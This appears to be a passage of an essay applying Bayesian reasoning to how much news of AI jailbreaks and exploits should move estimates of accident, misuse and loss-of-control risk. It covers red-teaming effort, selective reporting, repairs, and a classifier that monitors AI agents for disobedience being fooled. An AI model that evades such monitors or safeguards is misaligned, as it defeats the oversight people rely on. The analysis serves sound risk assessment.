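Yudkowsky calls this rule conservation of expected evidence. His essay of the same name gives an example of people breaking it, taken from the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of witch trials. A wicked life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, but so did a good life, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. People at each trial heard only one half of this argument, so they could easily miss that no behaviour would have counted in her favour.

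Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. A pessimist might say that a discovered flaw shows how unreliable AI is, and that a system with no discovered flaws must be hiding them well. An optimist might be reassured by a flaw because it shows that AI is weak, and by the lack of one because it shows that AI is safe. Neither can be right about a single danger. But the optimist could be consistent if the two remarks concerned different dangers. In the example, finding a flaw lowers the danger of losing control, while searching and finding none lowers the danger of accidents.

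The rule also determines how far each result moves the estimate. A clean search moves the accident estimate by 6.5 points and a find moves it by only 2.8, because the find was more than twice as likely. Someone who is nearly sure of a result can learn very little from getting it, but would have to revise their views a great deal if they didn't.

### When everyone expects a flaw

Suppose the search is so thorough, or the definition of an exploit so loose, that the search would almost certainly succeed against any system, with chances of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.0. A find then lowers the probability that the system is robust only from 30% to 29%. The accident estimate rises from 14.5% to 14.6%, and the loss-of-control estimate falls from 4.8% to 4.7%.

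News of another jailbreak is close to this case, because AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

People tend to make too much of evidence this weak. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People overreacted when a signal should have raised their probability from 50% to less than 60%, and they treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. They underreacted when a signal should have raised their probability above about two-thirds. The researchers found a similar pattern in more than 5 million sports-betting transactions and in the prices of stock options, where people have real money at stake.

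The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants knew exactly how reliable each signal was. People who read about jailbreaks never know this. Moving an estimate by two percentage points instead of one would do little harm if it happened once. It matters more for someone who reads about a new jailbreak every week and becomes slightly more worried, or slightly more relaxed, each time.

Such a person can check whether they are overreacting. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "yes", and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. They prove that for someone who follows the rules of probability, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has an uncertainty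 of

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Each jump of ten percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the movement, so this person should expect, on average, no more than nine such jumps before the question is settled, however much news there is. Someone who swings between 10% and 20% with every headline will soon exceed that and is probably reacting to noise.

### How hard people searched

The chance of finding an exploit depends on the search effort as well as the system, so the same discovery can mean different things after different searches. The table adds a brief search to the two already described. The brief search has a 0.02 chance of finding an exploit in a robust system, a 0.3 chance in one with hidden gaps and a 0.9 chance in a shallow one.

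| Search | Accident danger after a find | After no find | Loss-of-control danger after a find | After no find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 16.4% | 13.8% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Determined | 17.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| Almost certain to succeed | 14.6% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 8.0% |

Finding a flaw quickly is strong evidence that the system is shallow. It raises the probability of that from 10% to 33%, so it lowers the loss-of-control estimate the most. It raises the accident estimate less than finding a flaw after a determined search does, because people would learn not to trust a system that broke so easily. A brief search that finds nothing is only slightly reassuring about accidents. For example, years of ordinary use by enthusiasts and professionals had not revealed KataGo's ring weakness.

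Effort is even more informative when everyone expects a find. In AISI's tests, for example, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, as Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks*. If a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up at any moment of a search, and takes *T* on average to find, the chance of finding one within time *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

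If one safeguard takes testers an average of 10 minutes to break and another takes an average of 7 hours, testers would break the first within ten minutes 63% of the time and the second only 2.4% of the time. A jailbreak found that quickly therefore favours the weaker safeguard by about 27 to 1. Within a 40-hour work week, testers would break either safeguard more than 99% of the time, so learning only that they had found a jailbreak that week would hardly help to tell the two apart.

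FAR.AI's leaderboard measures in dollars how much effort it takes to break a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

The effort people put into finding flaws also changes over time. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest for breaking AI models, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). More prize money should lead people to find more jailbreaks even if the models stay the same or improve. A rising count of jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence that safeguards are getting worse, unless someone also counts the hours people spent looking.

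### Which results people hear about

In the example so far, people learn the result of the search whether or not it finds a flaw. In practice, a team that fails to break a famous system has less reason to publish than one that succeeds, and may say nothing.

Suppose ten teams search the imaginary system separately, each as likely to succeed as the determined search. Even if the system is robust, there is about an 89% chance that at least one team succeeds, and under the other two hypotheses a success is practically certain. A reader who hears only that somebody has found an exploit should therefore change their estimates very little, to 14.8% for accidents and 4.6% for loss of control.

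If the reader then learned that the other nine teams had found nothing, they should become nearly certain that the system was robust, because a system with hidden gaps would almost never survive nine searches out of ten. The estimated accident danger would fall to about 5%, and the loss-of-control danger would rise to about 10%. Real teams often use the same methods and fail for the same reasons, so their nine failures would be weaker evidence. But the missing results could still reverse the conclusion people drew from the one result they heard about.

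What a listener should conclude from a report depends on how the speaker chose what to report. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, where heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they reported every head they saw, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

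The same problem affects published research in general. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, lists biased estimates and distorted beliefs among the results of selective publication. Nobody knows how many searches for flaws in strong Go engines failed and went unreported. Wang and colleagues mention another team that trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against a private copy of AlphaZero when the engine used 800 visits a move. Two published successes on different engines are better evidence than one, but they don't show how often such searches succeed.

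Selection distorts estimates of how common exploits are more than it distorts judgments about whether a particular exploit is real. *Always the last place you look!* (2012), a philosophy of statistics post, distinguishes looking for something known to exist from searching for an effect that may not exist. In the second case, researchers must account for the search itself, because a physicist who examines enough data may mistake a coincidence for a new particle. The Go researchers could replay their attack in a thousand new games, so coincidence was not a plausible explanation for their success.

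A reader can sometimes learn from what a critic leaves out. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky considers someone paid to argue for one side, who gives one fact after another in its favour. The listener's confidence should rise while the arguer keeps talking and drop when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more facts. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018) shows mathematically that when the audience expects selection, it can make evidence either more or less accurate, depending on how the data are distributed. If skilled attackers spend a year on a system and can show only a trivial bypass, that should count in the system's favour.

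A minor flaw suggests that a system has no worse one only if the attackers have finished searching. The Go team's first attack on KataGo turned out to rely on a scoring technicality, but the team was still searching and soon found the ring attack, which exposed a worse weakness. Before then, a reader might reasonably have concluded that KataGo had no such weakness.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome fact as selectively reported. Attackers prefer to publish the flaws they find, and developers prefer to publish failed attacks, such as the 198,000 attempts that produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defence. Each side therefore has a motive to reveal what the other would leave out. FAR.AI's leaderboard is better evidence because it lists both the models that were broken and those that withstood attack under the same conditions.

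### Whether a repair held

People can learn more about a flaw by fixing it. If it was an isolated mistake, there should be little else to find afterward, but if it came from a general weakness, it will probably return in another form.

After the determined search in the example finds an exploit, the developer repairs the system and researchers run a fresh search. We assume the chance that this search finds nothing is 0.8 if the system was robust apart from the one fault, 0.2 if it has hidden gaps and 0.05 if it is shallow.

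| | Accident danger | Loss-of-control danger |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| After the first find | 17.3% | 3.2% |
| The repair then holds | 15.2% | 5.0% |
| The repair then fails | 17.9% | 2.6% |

If a repair holds, it cancels most of the effect of the original discovery, but if it fails, both estimates move a little further in the same direction. These figures assume that the repair doesn't change the system's general nature, so they would understate the benefit of a repair that also removed gaps nobody had found.

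A fresh search for attacks is essential because a developer can nearly always train a system to resist an attack it has already seen. Passing a test against the old attack is therefore almost equally likely under every hypothesis. KataGo's repairs passed that test, but Tseng and colleagues found that they did not hold against newly trained adversaries, which favours the hypothesis of hidden gaps.

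### Flaws in safeguards

The three hypotheses concern how competent a system is. A jailbreak is about equally likely under each of them, so finding one should change only the estimate of misuse risk and leave the estimates of accident and loss-of-control risk roughly unchanged.

Davies provides some evidence that models' competence and their resistance to jailbreaks are nearly independent. Across the models AISI had tested, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for about a tenth of the variation in that resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to engineering work rather than to more intelligent models.

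The estimate should also depend on which safeguard failed. Davies reports that testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. A jailbreak that produces insults or recipes for illegal drugs is therefore weak evidence that anyone could get help with a biological weapon.

An exception is a safeguard that is itself an AI system whose judgement people rely on elsewhere. Someone could then apply the three hypotheses to the safeguard instead of the model it protects. If a company used the same classifier to block dangerous requests and to monitor its AI agents for disobedience, a jailbreak that fooled the classifier would be a reason to raise the loss-of-control estimate as well.

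### From a belief to a decision

A change from 14.5% to 17.3% may seem too small to matter, but it can reverse a decision. Suppose a hospital would gain 15 units of benefit from using the imaginary system, and an accident would cost it 100. If the hospital never has the system tested, it should expect to gain

15 − (14.5% × 100) = 0.5

so using the system is just worthwhile. If it first commissions the determined search and the search finds an exploit, the expected result of using the system is 15 − 17.3 = −2.3, and the hospital should refuse. If the search finds nothing, the expected gain is 15 − 8 = 7. There is a 30% chance of that, so the average gain from searching first is

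(0.3 × 7) + (0.7 × 0) = 2.1

The search is therefore worth up to 1.6 units to the hospital, more than three times what the hospital could expect to gain by skipping it. The hospital still cannot expect the search to raise or lower its estimate on average, as conservation of expected evidence requires. It benefits because it can act differently depending on the result.

By the same calculation, the brief search is worth about 0.4 units. The search that almost always succeeds is worth nothing for this decision, because the hospital would use the system whatever the result. It might still be useful to the developer, who needs the details of an exploit to fix the flaw.

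People seem to choose badly between weak and strong tests. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three signals, the participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Someone who keeps commissioning tests that are certain to produce a jailbreak may be making the same mistake. They would often learn more from a search with a fixed budget and a real chance of finding none.

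A change in belief can also leave a decision unchanged. In the example, finding the flaw lowers the estimated danger of losing control from 4.8% to 3.2%. Suppose losing control would cost 10,000 units and a precaution would cut the danger by a tenth. The precaution is worth 48 units before the flaw is found and about 32 after. If it costs five units, the hospital or the developer should take it either way, without having to settle whether the flaw was reassuring.

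People can agree on some precautions without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. FAR.AI's minimal standard for safeguards is an example. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it consists entirely of defences that some developers already use in their products. The makers of a model that can be broken for under $300 could adopt them whether they think the chance of a catastrophe is 20% or 0.1%.
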